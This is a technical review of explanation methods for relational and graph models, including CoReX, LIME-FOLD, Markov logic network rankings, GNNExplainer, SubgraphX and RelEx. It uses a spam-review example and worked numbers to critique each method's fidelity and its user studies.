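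Rabold suggests that relations in the goldfish photograph may not have mattered much to the network. The experiment cannot show this, because with masking, Aleph could learn from a condition such as "p1 is left of p2" only that both patches were visible. The rules' accuracy is also weak evidence about the network's behaviour. They classified 94.5% of the goldfish copies correctly, but always predicting "goldfish" would have scored 91%.

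### CoReX: relations between a network's own concepts

In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) took a different approach to photographs. Their method, CoReX, finds the relevant parts of an image by looking inside a convolutional network, which scans the image with many small filters. CoReX traces the output back to the filters of the last convolutional layer and gives each one a positive or negative relevance score. It treats each filter as a concept, such as a teapot's handle, draws a polygon around the region where the concept appears, and records how the polygons lie relative to each other.

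Aleph then learns rules from several hundred images at once, using the network's predictions as labels. One possible rule is that an object is a teapot and not a vase if it has a spout to the right of a handle. CoReX learns such rules without swapped or masked pictures, so irregular shapes are not a problem. But unlike LIME, it needs access to the network's internals, and its rules describe the network's behaviour on a set of images rather than near a single input.

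Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four pairs of classes. They measured fidelity as the share of images on which the rules and the network gave the same answer. They also measured the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, after switching off some of its filters. They first switched off the filters for concepts with little relevance, then also those for concepts that appeared in the rules. The table gives results for test images, except for teapots and vases, for which only training images were available.

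| Classes | Fidelity of the rules | F1 without irrelevant concepts | F1 also without rule concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal faces and faces with features rearranged (Picasso) | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men (Adience) | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases (ImageNet) | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cancerous and healthy tissue (PathMNIST) | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The Picasso faces are the best test of relations because both classes contain eyes, a nose and a mouth and differ only in how these are arranged. The network's score fell most on these images, and it fell even further on the training images, from 0.992 to 0.299. For teapots and tissue, the network did just as well without the concepts in the rules, so it must have had other ways to reach the same answers.

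The drop on the Picasso faces is good evidence that the network uses the concepts named in the rules. But masking a filter removes a concept rather than a relation, so the drop doesn't show that the network uses "above" or "left of" in the way the rules do. Finzel and colleagues also don't compare the drop with the effect of masking equally many relevant concepts from outside the rules. To test a relation directly, they would have to move the parts of a face and check whether the network's output changes as the rule predicts.

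The fidelity figures are less impressive than they look. CoReX learned separate rules for the training and the test images, and the researchers appear to have measured the fidelity of each set on the same images it was learned from. The background facts also include the sign of each concept's relevance. Since the relevance scores add up to the network's output, these signs already contain part of the answer the rules have to reproduce. With Popper, another ILP system, fidelity on the Picasso faces was only 0.85 to 0.89.

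The rules can be hard to read, too. On the Picasso training images, the most widely applicable rule was "concept 357 is above concept 407", which covered 44 of the 257 images that the network classified as normal faces. Users can't understand such a rule until someone has looked at example images and named the concepts. The full set of rules for these images used 44 concepts.

Four people experienced in identifying birds ranked explanations for pairs of similar species. They preferred CoReX's combination of highlighted images and verbal rules to either one alone, and they also ranked official descriptions of the species highly. Their agreement was moderate for sparrows (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but low for blackbirds (0.18). The study measured what the experts found useful and did not test whether they could predict the network's answers.

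### Near misses

A near miss is an example that narrowly falls outside a class. A picture whose score falls below θ after one swap is a near miss, and showing it beside the original could explain "left of" without logical notation. The 2019 paper proposes supplementing rules with such counterexamples. Finzel and colleagues cite later work that uses near misses in this way, including a system that contrasts facial expressions of pain and disgust.

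CoReX produces contrastive explanations from its rules. When an image fails a rule, a program checks the conditions one by one and lists the concepts and relations that are missing. In one case, the network correctly classified an image as a teapot, but the image failed the rules because the spout was not among the most relevant concepts for that image. The explanation is correct about the rule, but it does not show that the network needs a spout to recognise a teapot.

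A picture made by swapping objects does not have this problem, because the black box has classified it. If the original scores 0.90 and the swapped version 0.10, the user knows that this change affects the model's output, even if several rules could explain it.

### Rules for tables

*Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) also combines LIME with rule learning, but to explain a model's behaviour on a whole table. Its system, LIME-FOLD, runs LIME on every row and keeps only the features that LIME lists for that row. An ILP algorithm called FOLD then learns rules from the reduced data. The black box in the experiments was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

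FOLD learns general rules with exceptions. In a standard example, it first learns that birds fly, then finds that the rule wrongly covers a penguin, and adds an exception:

fly(X) ← bird(X), not ab0(X)

ab0(X) ← penguin(X)

Here ab0 is a predicate that FOLD creates to mark abnormal cases. From a table of heart patients, FOLD learned that chest pain of the asymptomatic type indicates heart disease unless the patient has no narrowed major vessels.

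On ten standard tables, LIME-FOLD reached an average F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Aleph on the original data. Aleph's average was still 0.82 when it learned from the data that LIME had reduced, although it then usually needed fewer rules. LIME-FOLD's higher score may therefore be mostly due to FOLD, but Shakerin and Gupta report no results for FOLD without LIME. They also reduced each table before dividing it into training and test rows, so LIME and XGBoost had already picked out the important features of the test rows, an advantage that Aleph lacked on the original data.

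LIME-FOLD's rules use the notation of first-order logic, but they are not relational, because no predicate connects one patient with another, or one review with another by the same author. Each fact links a row's identifier to a value, as in blood_pressure(135, 2), which means that row 135 has a blood pressure in interval 2. All the conditions in a rule concern the same row, so the rule could be written without variables, as ordinary conditions on columns.

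FOLD could use a fact such as SameAuthor(r1, r2) if it were given one, but LIME selects the facts, and it can only select from the columns of a single row. Shakerin and Gupta observe that LIME ignores interactions between features and suggest that ILP could help by constructing new features.

### Networks built from relational features

Another approach is the deep relational machine, a neural network whose inputs are relational features, such as whether a molecule contains two rings that share a bond. Each input has a readable definition, but later layers combine the inputs into numbers that have no such definition.

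Srinivasan and colleagues, whose relational features for toy trains appeared in the previous section, designed compositional relational machines to extend these definitions to the rest of the network. Each node has a relational feature built from those of the nodes that feed into it. The input nodes have simple features, such as "the train has a short car" and "the train has a closed car". A node above them can join the two into "the train has a short car and a closed car", and another node can require that both descriptions apply to the same car.

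The network's structure is random, and ordinary neural-network training sets the strength of its connections. To explain a prediction, a user can start from a node that contributed strongly and trace its feature back to the simple features it was built from. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the networks on two artificial datasets, where they could compare the explanations with the correct ones. On ten real datasets, they used such a network as the second model described in the previous section, which learns to reproduce another model's predictions.

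## Explaining predictions that depend on other records

The suspect review r1 differs from a molecule or a block image because part of the evidence for its classification is in another record, the same author's review r2.

### Evidence outside the review

An invented example shows what happens to that evidence when LIME explains r1. Suppose a model adds up the evidence for spam in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of spam. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and higher log-odds mean a higher probability. The word "amazing" in r1 adds 0.4, and the link to r2, which Yelp has already filtered as spam, adds 1.6. Nothing else affects the result.

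| "Amazing" in r1 | Link to r2 | Log-odds | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| No | Yes | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.500 |

LIME perturbs only the text of r1, so its samples cover only the first two rows. The surrogate 0.832 + 0.049 × "amazing" fits them perfectly. "Amazing" gets a weight of 0.049 and every other word gets 0. The effect of the link ends up in the constant, which is not in the list of weighted words. A user who notices that the constant is high still cannot tell that r2 is the reason, because a model that simply classifies most reviews as spam could have the same constant.

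The link also makes the word look less important. Without r2, deleting "amazing" would lower the probability by 0.099, about twice as much as with r2, because a given change in log-odds has less effect on a probability close to 1. If LIME fitted log-odds instead of probabilities, the word would have a weight of 0.4 with or without r2, but the link's 1.6 would still be part of the constant.

An explainer that could also switch off the link could use all four rows. If the rows were weighted equally, a linear surrogate would then have coefficients of 0.31 for the link and 0.07 for the word. Switching off the link requires access to the other records and a definition of "off". It could mean that r2 has a different author, does not exist or is genuine, and the model's prediction may differ in each case.

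### Markov logic networks

A Markov logic network (MLN) can represent both kinds of evidence in one model. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, define it as a set of first-order formulas, each with a weight. Given a finite list of objects, the formulas assign a probability to every possible world, meaning every way of making each ground atom true or false:

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢnᵢ(x))

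Here x is a world and wᵢ is the weight of formula i. A grounding is a copy of a formula with named objects in place of its variables, and nᵢ(x) is the number of groundings of formula i that are true in x. The constant Z makes the probabilities of all worlds add up to 1. In an MLN with positive weights, violating a rule makes a world less probable, other things being equal, rather than impossible as in ordinary logic.

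The spam example needs two formulas:

Word(amazing, R) → Spam(R), with weight 0.4

SameAuthor(R, S) ∧ Spam(S) → Spam(R), with weight 1.6

If the words, the authors and the status of r2 are known, only Spam(r1) is unknown, so there are two possible worlds. An if-then formula is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. Both formulas are therefore true for r1 if r1 is spam and false if it is not. All other groundings have the same truth value in both worlds and cancel out. The world in which r1 is spam is e^(0.4 + 1.6), or 7.39, times as probable as the other, which gives the probability of 0.881 in the table. Deleting "amazing" makes the first formula's condition false. The formula is then true in both worlds, so it cancels out too, and the log-odds fall to 1.6.

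In this example, the weights are exactly the contributions to the log-odds. Richardson and Domingos warn that this is not generally true, because formulas usually share atoms, and it may then be impossible to change the truth of one formula without changing the truth of another.

Most MLNs also have far too many worlds to list. Richardson and Domingos tested theirs on data about a university department with 12 predicates and 2,707 named objects, which allow more than 4.1 million ground atoms. They estimated probabilities by Gibbs sampling, which moves through the worlds at random. At each step, the sampler takes one unknown atom and draws a new value for it, given the current values of the others. This takes fairly little computation because only the formulas that contain the atom affect the draw. After enough steps, the share of samples in which an atom is true approximates its probability.

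### Ranking the formulas

People can read the formulas of an MLN, but this does not tell them why it classified a particular review as spam. A formula has the same weight for every review, so a list of formulas in order of weight would give every review the same explanation. In 2019, Al Farabi and colleagues proposed ranking the formulas separately for each query, which is the atom whose probability the user wants to understand. Their method works as follows:

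1. It fixes the atoms whose values are known and gives the others random values.
2. It runs Gibbs sampling. Whenever the sampler reaches the query q, the method compares the current world with q true and with q false.
3. It records the contribution of each formula j to the log-odds of q, which is wⱼ × [nⱼ(q true) − nⱼ(q false)].
4. It averages each formula's contributions over all visits to q and ranks the formulas by these averages.

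In every sample for r1, the word contributes 0.4 and the author link contributes 1.6. The explanation would therefore list the link first, whereas text-only LIME does not list it.

Al Farabi and colleagues use two formulas to illustrate how a ranking can depend on the evidence: R(x) ∧ S₁(x), with weight 0.5, and R(x) ∧ S₂(x), with weight 0.6. The query is R(a). Without any evidence, S₁(a) is true in 58% of samples and S₂(a) in 59%, so the average contributions are 0.29 and 0.36, and the second formula ranks first. If S₁(a) is known to be true and S₂(a) false, the contributions are 0.5 and 0, and the first formula ranks first.

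The paper then adds a third formula, S₁(x) ∧ S₂(x), with weight 0.7. This formula does not mention R, but it makes S₁ and S₂ more likely, which raises the probability of R(a) from 0.65 to 0.68 when there is no evidence. The paper's chart measures influence differently from the method and gives this formula a share. The method always gives it zero, because changing R(a) never changes whether the formula is true. Similarly, if the model had to infer from the wording of r2 that r2 is spam, the explanation of r1 would list the author link but not the words in r2 that make the link count as evidence.

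### An average that does not add up

Al Farabi and colleagues also present a theorem that, with enough samples, the average contributions add up to a number proportional to the log-odds of the query q, but this is not true in general. In each sample, the contributions add up to the log-odds of q given the current values of the other atoms. Averaging the corresponding conditional probabilities gives the probability of q, but averaging their log-odds usually doesn't give the log-odds of q. The proof wrongly replaces the logarithm of a sum over worlds with a sum of logarithms.

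In the example with two formulas and no evidence, the difference is small, since the average contributions add up to 0.65 and the log-odds of R(a) are 0.63. The difference can be larger when reviews depend on each other. Suppose it is unknown whether r2 is spam, and its text gives no evidence either way. The author formula then adds 1.6 to the log-odds of r1 in samples where r2 is spam, and subtracts 1.6 in samples where r2 is genuine.

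| Status of r2 | Share of samples | Word in r1 | Author link | Log-odds of r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Genuine | 43% | 0.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The true log-odds of r1 are 0.40, the same as they would be without the link, because r2 has no evidence of its own. r2 is spam in more than half the samples only because "amazing" makes r1 slightly more likely to be spam, and the link then makes r2 more likely to be spam too. The method counts r2's effect back on r1 as new evidence and attributes about a third of the total to the link.

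The theorem fails even though it claims only proportionality, because the scaling factor varies. Here the average contributions would need scaling down by a third, but they need no scaling when r2 is known to be spam. The sum is exact whenever the conditional log-odds of the query are the same in every sampled world. This is guaranteed if all the other atoms are known, and a second result in the paper correctly covers one such case. The Yelp spam model does not meet that condition, because it infers unknown ratings together with the status of several linked reviews. Its averages still show how strongly each formula favours "spam" in a typical sample, but they are not a breakdown of the model's probability.

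### The Yelp study

Al Farabi and colleagues tested their explanations with 1,000 Yelp reviews and about 60 students from a machine-learning course or club. One group saw LIME's explanations and the other saw the MLN's. Neither group knew which method it was rating.

In the first task, an MLN predicted whether Yelp would filter a review as spam, with an F1 score of about 0.7. The researchers translated its formulas into English and showed the five most important ones with their weights. In the second task, they hid some words of each review, and another MLN inferred the missing words and the review's sentiment together, with an accuracy of about 0.9. It could use other reviews by the same person because one of its formulas represented people's tendency to reuse the same words for good or bad ratings. Both groups saw only weighted words in this task, but the MLN's list could include hidden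 words.

Participants rated the MLN explanations higher than LIME's in both tasks. The MLN explanations also scored higher for helping participants understand and trust the classifier, and for whether participants could apply what they had learned to new reviews. A final question asked whether participants would have liked more explanation (scored 1), less (2) or the amount they got (3). The mean was 2.22 for the MLN explanations and 1.63 for LIME's (p = 0.03).

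This scoring favours the MLN explanations, because a participant who found one too long gave it a higher score than a participant who found a LIME explanation too short. Since there were only three possible answers, the published means and standard deviations can be used to estimate how many people gave each. In the LIME group, about 31% were satisfied and nearly all the others wanted more. In the MLN group, about half were satisfied, a little over a quarter wanted more and about a fifth wanted less. If both complaints counted equally, the satisfaction rates would be compared directly, at roughly 50% for MLN and 31% for LIME, and the difference would not be statistically significant with 30 people in each group.

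A more basic problem is that the two methods explained different models. LIME explained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that here used only the words of each review. The researchers had used SVM weights as a starting point for the MLN, but the SVM contained no formulas about authors or restaurants, so an explanation of it that mentioned r2 would have been wrong. The higher ratings may therefore reflect a preference for the relational model's reasons over the text model's, whichever method produced the explanations.

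The researchers could have run LIME on the MLN by deleting words from a review, repeating the inference and recording the new probability each time. Both methods would then have explained the same predictions. LIME would still have missed the author link, as in the example of r1, because it perturbs only the review's words, but showing this does not require a user study.

The study also measured people's preferences rather than the explanations' fidelity to the model. Participants said whether they thought they could predict the classifier's answers, but did not have to predict any. A convincing sentence about a shared author might get a high rating even if that link had little effect on the model.

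The method also needs the model's formulas and weights, so it is not model-agnostic. It could not explain the SVM, or a neural network that had learned the same pattern from linked reviews.

### Explaining a smaller network

Al Farabi's dissertation, *Explanation Techniques using Markov Logic Network*, describes why explaining large MLNs is computationally difficult. Attributing a prediction to formulas first requires probabilistic inference. With Gibbs sampling, this can take extremely long because the sampler changes one atom at a time and each atom may appear in many groundings. If the sampler stops too early, the samples and any explanations based on them do not represent the model.

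In a 2021 paper, Al Farabi and colleagues therefore explain several smaller networks instead of the full one. They also define the importance of a formula f for a query Q in a new way:

I(f, Q) = E[n_f given Q] − E[n_f] = ∂ ln P(Q) / ∂w_f

All the quantities take the known evidence into account. The first expression is the average number of true groundings of f when Q is true, minus the average number overall. The second is the rate at which the logarithm of Q's probability changes with the weight of f. The two are equal, so the importance is a property of the whole model's prediction, not an average of separate conditional log-odds.

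This definition handles the unlabelled r2 correctly. It gives the author link an importance of 0, because raising the link's weight would not change the probability of r1.

When r2 is known to be spam, however, the definition gives the word and the link the same importance, although the link adds four times as much to the log-odds. Each formula is true for r1 if r1 is spam and false otherwise, so each has an importance of 1 − 0.881 = 0.119. The definition measures sensitivity to a small change in a formula's weight, not the effect of its current weight. Multiplying each importance by the formula's weight would restore the four-to-one ratio, with 0.19 for the link and 0.05 for the word.

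The researchers build the smaller networks, which they call coalitions, by first grouping objects that appear in similar formulas, such as users with similar reviews. They then draw some objects from each group, leaving out a grounding if a similar one is already in the coalition. This preserves more of the relational structure than picking groundings at random, which can easily separate a review from the link that explains it. Finally, they rank the formulas within each coalition and combine the rankings into one list.

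Coalitions with larger importance values get less weight in the combined list, but the weighting has little effect when there are many coalitions. With 20 coalitions, one with average values has a weight of 0.95, and one with values twice the average has a weight of 0.90.

The researchers compared the methods on 1,544 Yelp reviews, 650 tweets about COVID-19 and 1,000 newsgroup articles. One test used only the evidence named in an explanation to predict the class of each text. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

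| Method | Reviews | Tweets | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions that preserve structure | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Random coalitions | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Full network (2019 method) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The first three rows give the most informative comparison because all three methods start from the same MLN and can use the same formulas. The large advantage over random coalitions suggests that the choice of groundings matters, not just the smaller size. LIME and SHAP could use only words, so their lower scores partly reflect missing information. An explanation that predicts the class well must contain useful evidence, but that evidence may not be what decided the model's original prediction.

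In another test, the researchers compared the explanations with annotations by two people, who marked the words that best explained each text's class. Marking the relevant links by hand was too difficult, so the researchers counted a link as correct if a program rated the two linked texts as similar. A link between two spam reviews with completely different wording would therefore count as incorrect, even if the model relied on it.

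They also asked 50 graduate students to rate explanations on a five-point scale, with each student seeing only one method. The students rated both MLN methods higher than LIME. For the coalition method, they gave the relational part of the explanation a mean rating of 4.42 and the words 3.84, a statistically significant difference. But the display averaged the importance of the relational formulas instead of showing individual links. A moderator could see from it that links mattered for r1 and how strongly they supported the prediction, but not which review to look up.

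### Proofs and other rule-based explanations

ProbLog is a programming language that combines logical rules with uncertain facts. In *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010), an explanation is a minimal set of uncertain facts that proves the query when combined with the rules and the certain facts. The explanation's probability is the probability that all the facts in the set are true.

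Suppose reviews r1 and r2 come from different accounts. The accounts belong to the same person with probability 0.9, and r2 is spam with probability 0.8. If a rule makes any review spam when its author has written another spam review, these two facts together are an explanation of Spam(r1). ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the explanation has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a second, independent proof based on the wording of r1 has a probability of 0.3, the probability that at least one proof holds is 1 − 0.28 × 0.7, or about 0.80.

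A moderator could check such a proof fact by fact, which is harder with a list of average contributions. But such proofs require a model that reaches its conclusions by proof, whereas an MLN weighs formulas for and against a conclusion. *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* (2023) reinterprets ProbLog programs as arguments, which could lead to other kinds of explanation, including interactive ones. The paper leaves the question of whether these would increase users' trust to future work.

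All these methods need access to the rules. Zhang and colleagues designed RelEx to explain rule-based models and graph neural networks from their outputs alone.

Weighted formulas can also help check explanations of models that contain no rules. In *Verifying Relational Explanations* (2024), Thapa Magar, Shakya and colleagues use them to check explanations from GNNExplainer, which explains a graph neural network's prediction by selecting a small part of the graph. They point out that most people can judge whether a highlighted word or image patch makes sense, but judging a set of links often takes expert knowledge.

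The method makes several simplified versions of the graph and runs GNNExplainer on each. It builds a probabilistic model from the results, with one weighted formula for each link that appears in any of the explanations. It then adds the explanation of the original graph and measures how much the model's probabilities change. In one example, a link with little support from the other explanations needs a GNNExplainer confidence above 90% to have the same effect as a well-supported link at about 60%.

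To test the scores, the researchers removed highly ranked links, trained a new network on the reduced graph and counted how many predictions changed. On several datasets, removing the links their method ranked highest changed more predictions than removing those GNNExplainer itself ranked highest. On WebKB, a set of linked web pages, the two rankings performed about equally well, perhaps because the network was only 50–60% accurate. Because the researchers retrained the network each time, the test shows which links are useful for learning the task, and these may differ from the links the original network relied on.

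## Explaining graph models by masking links

Explainers for graph models hide links between records, such as r1's link to r2, where LIME hides words or patches within one record.

### What a graph network computes

A graph consists of nodes, such as reviews, and links between them, also called edges. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) divides each layer of a graph neural network (GNN) into three steps. The network computes a message for every linked pair of nodes, combines the messages that arrive at each node, and uses the result to update that node's representation.

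A made-up two-layer network shows how information travels. In each layer, a node's new score is its old score plus half the sum of its neighbours' old scores. Based only on their wording, reviews r1, r2 and r4 start with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. r2 and r4 review the same restaurant. r2 is linked to both r1 and r4, which are not linked to each other. After one layer, r1 has 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 and r2 has 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. After two layers, r1 has 0.35 + 0.475 = 0.825, part of which comes from r4 through r2.

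In a network with L layers, information can cross at most L links, so nothing more than L links away from a node can affect its prediction. Ying and colleagues call the part of the graph that can affect the prediction the node's computation graph. The computation graph is therefore the natural unit to explain, much as the text of a single review is for LIME.

The table shows r1's final score with each link present or cut.

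| Link r1–r2 | Link r2–r4 | Final score of r1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.825 |
| Present | Cut | 0.625 |
| Cut | Present | 0.1 |
| Cut | Cut | 0.1 |

Cutting r2–r4 lowers the score by 0.2 only if r1–r2 is in place. This network only adds and halves scores, yet no list with one weight per link can reproduce all four rows. Interactions between links are therefore normal in graph models, even very simple ones. Ying and colleagues give the example of a link that matters only when another path completes a cycle, and conclude that a sum of separate contributions cannot represent the joint effect.

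### GNNExplainer's learned mask

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the computation graph that is enough to keep the prediction. Trying every part is impossible, because a graph with 30 links has about a billion subsets of links. Ying and colleagues therefore give each link a strength between 0 and 1 and adjust all the strengths together. In its practical form, the method minimises

−log P(predicted class | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + penalties

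A is the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The mask M has one adjustable number per link, and σ turns each number into a strength between 0 and 1. The sign ⊙ means that each strength multiplies the matching entry of A. X holds the nodes' features. One penalty grows with the total size of the mask, and another pushes each strength towards 0 or 1. Finally, the method drops the weak links and shows the rest. It can also learn a mask over features, replacing hidden features with values from other nodes.

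The method finds the mask by gradient descent, so it needs the gradients of the network it explains and is not model-agnostic in LIME's sense. Ying and colleagues call it model-agnostic because it works with many kinds of GNN. Their derivation also assumes that the objective is convex, so that any local minimum is also the global one. They concede that this is false for neural networks but rely on their experience that the search often finds a good explanation anyway.

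During the search, the network has to process links with strengths such as 0.4, which never occur in real data. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) call this the "introduced evidence" problem, because such values may add meaning or noise that the original graph did not contain.

The objective also rewards links that are sufficient for the prediction, even if they are not necessary. Suppose a model labels r1 as spam if at least one linked review is spam, and r1 is linked to two spam reviews, r2 and r5. Keeping the link to r2 is enough to preserve the prediction, and the size penalty discourages keeping the link to r5 as well. The user sees only the link to r2, although removing it from the graph would not change the prediction.

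### GraphLIME's features

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) outputs a list of features, although its name suggests that it applies LIME to links. It uses the graph only to choose the data for the surrogate. To explain a node, it collects all nodes within N links of it, together with their features and the black box's predictions for them. These existing nodes replace LIME's perturbations.

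For each pair of nodes, the surrogate, HSIC Lasso, records how similar the predictions are and how similar the nodes are in each feature. It then looks for a small set of features whose similarity patterns, added together with non-negative weights, best match the pattern of the predictions. This can detect curved relationships that a straight line would miss. But because the weights cannot be negative, the output doesn't indicate whether a feature counts for or against the class.

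For r1, GraphLIME could list words that vary with the spam predictions among nearby reviews, but it could not list r2. Because it never alters an input, it could also list a word that the model ignores, if spam reviews in that neighbourhood happen to contain it. Huang and colleagues leave explanations in terms of graph structure to future work.

The GraphLIME paper tested ordinary LIME on graph networks. One test labeled a random 30% of the features untrustworthy and checked whether simulated users could tell which predictions depended on them. For a GNN called GraphSAGE on Cora, a network of scientific papers, the F1 scores with ten features per explanation were 95.3% for GraphLIME, 89.3% for LIME and 77.6% for GNNExplainer. However, the scoring rules differed. With LIME and GraphLIME, the simulated user removed the untrustworthy features and checked whether a linear model's prediction changed.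 With GNNExplainer, the simulated user rejected the prediction if the explanation contained a single untrustworthy feature, however little it mattered.

LIME did worse when Huang and colleagues added ten meaningless features to the data. Its explanations usually included one to four of them, while those of GraphLIME and GNNExplainer rarely included any. Both tests concern features, so neither measures how well a method finds links.

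### Searching for a connected subgraph

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches for a connected group of nodes instead of scoring links one by one. It starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time until the rest is small enough to show. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps the largest piece. It chooses which nodes to remove by Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on sequences of removals that have led to good results.

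The score of a subgraph is a Shapley value. The subgraph counts as one player, and each other node its messages can reach counts as another. The method draws random groups of these nodes and measures how much the output rises when the subgraph joins them. It leaves a node out by setting the node's features to zero but keeping its links, because graph networks react strongly to changes in structure. It queries the model only for outputs, but it also uses the number of layers to decide which nodes are within reach.

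On 50 molecules, removing the subgraphs SubgraphX selected lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer, which trains a second network to predict the important links. SubgraphX's scores are about three times as high as the others, or 200% higher, not 300% higher as the paper states. The test also favours SubgraphX, because its Shapley value measures roughly what the test does, the change in output when the subgraph is missing. GNNExplainer instead optimises for keeping the prediction when everything else is missing. SubgraphX was also slower, taking 78 seconds per molecule compared with 16 for GNNExplainer.

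Connected subgraphs are easier to read than scattered links, but a model may rely on two groups of atoms at opposite ends of a molecule. SubgraphX would then have to leave one out or include everything between them.

### RelEx: a graph network as the surrogate

RelEx, by Zhang and colleagues, is the closest counterpart of LIME for links. It explains the prediction for one node as follows:

1. It takes the node's computation graph.
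2. It draws random connected subgraphs. Starting from the node, it moves outwards by breadth-first search (nearest neighbours first), and includes each link it meets with a fixed probability.
3. It queries the black box with each subgraph and records the class probabilities.
4. It trains a graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN, to predict these answers from the links. This network is the surrogate.
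5. It learns a mask on the surrogate, much as GNNExplainer does on the original model. The mask has to keep the predicted class while using few links.

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to LIME's perturbations, queries and fit. Step 5 is new, and RelEx needs it because the surrogate's weights are not interpretable.

| | LIME for text | RelEx |
|---|---|---|
| Parts switched off | Words | Links |
| Combinations sampled | Any set of words | Connected subgraphs around the node |
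| Preference for nearby evidence | Kernel gives similar copies more weight | Sampling keeps nearby links more often |
| Surrogate | Linear model | Graph network |
| Explanation | Weights of the surrogate | Mask learned on the surrogate |
| Sign | For or against the class | Importance only |

RelEx's sampling avoids wasted queries. In the invented network above, r2–r4 has no effect on r1 once r1–r2 is missing, so RelEx never draws a sample that includes r2–r4 without r1–r2. But this sampling also changes what "local" means. LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies that resemble the whole original, while RelEx includes links near the node more often. If the probability is 0.7 and the links form a chain, the nearest link appears in 70% of samples, the second in 49% and the third in 34%. RelEx then weights all samples equally in the fit.

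A graph network used as the surrogate can represent the interaction in the table, which a linear surrogate cannot do with one weight per link. However, this adds a second approximation, since the surrogate may differ from the black box and the mask may then misrepresent the surrogate. LIME's users can check the surrogate's R², but Zhang and colleagues do not report how closely their surrogate matched the black box.

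Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of mask. RelEx-Sigmoid gives each link a strength between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a threshold to turn the strengths into a set of links. It also evaluates the surrogate on partial links, although the surrogate was trained only on whole ones. RelEx-Gumbel returns a set of links directly because it uses the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that approximates random yes-or-no choices but still has usable gradients.

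Two penalties keep the masks small. The first is the sum of all link strengths. The second is the square root of the sum of squared entries in each node's row of the mask, added up over all nodes. This second penalty is lower when links share nodes. Each link appears in the rows of both its ends, so two separate links of strength 1 give a penalty of 4, while two that meet at a node give √2 + 1 + 1, or about 3.41.

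RelEx can also produce several masks for one prediction by rewarding each new mask for differing from the previous ones. For an atom that belonged to both a five-sided and a six-sided ring, one mask contained the five-sided ring and another contained both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users choose the mask that makes most sense in their field, but this could simply confirm what users already believed about the model.

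In their survey, Yuan and colleagues object that the chain of approximations makes RelEx less trustworthy, and that the surrogate is unnecessary because an explainer can learn a mask on the original network. This is a good objection when the network's gradients are available, but it does not apply to models without gradients, which are the main reason for using RelEx.

### The RelEx results

Zhang and colleagues compared RelEx with GNNExplainer and two methods they adapted to graphs, Relational Anchors and a saliency method. Relational Anchors builds its rules from links instead of words. It samples the links outside the rule with the same breadth-first search, and counts a sample as a success if the probability of the original class stays above a threshold. The saliency method uses the gradient of the network's loss with respect to each link.

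The first test graph, TREE-GRID, is an artificial binary tree with small grids attached by random links. A three-layer GNN predicts whether a node belongs to the tree or a grid, and the structure around the node counts as the correct explanation. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen link from that structure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen link from outside it, so random scoring would give about 0.5.

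To measure infidelity, the researchers remove random groups of links and compare the sum of the explanation's scores for each group with the change in the black box's output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

| Test | Saliency | Relational Anchors | GNNExplainer | RelEx-Sigmoid | RelEx-Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREE-GRID, AUC | 0.435 | 0.507 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
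| TREE-GRID, infidelity | 0.120 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Rule-based model, AUC | – | 0.522 | – | 0.708 | 0.628 |
| Rule-based model, infidelity | – | 0.040 | – | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| MUTAG, infidelity | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.056 |

RelEx does about as well as GNNExplainer without using gradients, but neither does well on TREE-GRID. If a mask gives only a yes or no for each link, an AUC of 0.587 means the mask selects the correct links only 17 percentage points more often than the others. For example, it might include 60% of the grid's links and 43% of the rest. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per method without a margin of error, so the 0.02 gap between RelEx-Gumbel and GNNExplainer could be due to chance.

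The rule-based model is a hinge-loss Markov random field, which is similar to a Markov logic network but lets atoms have any truth value between 0 and 1. GNNExplainer and the saliency method cannot explain it because they need gradients through a neural network. RelEx-Sigmoid's score of 0.708 is the best evidence for the method, though it was compared only with relational Anchors.

MUTAG is a set of 188 molecules originally labeled by whether they cause mutations, but Zhang and colleagues explain predictions for single atoms. The worst infidelity is only 8% above the best, so this test hardly separates the methods.

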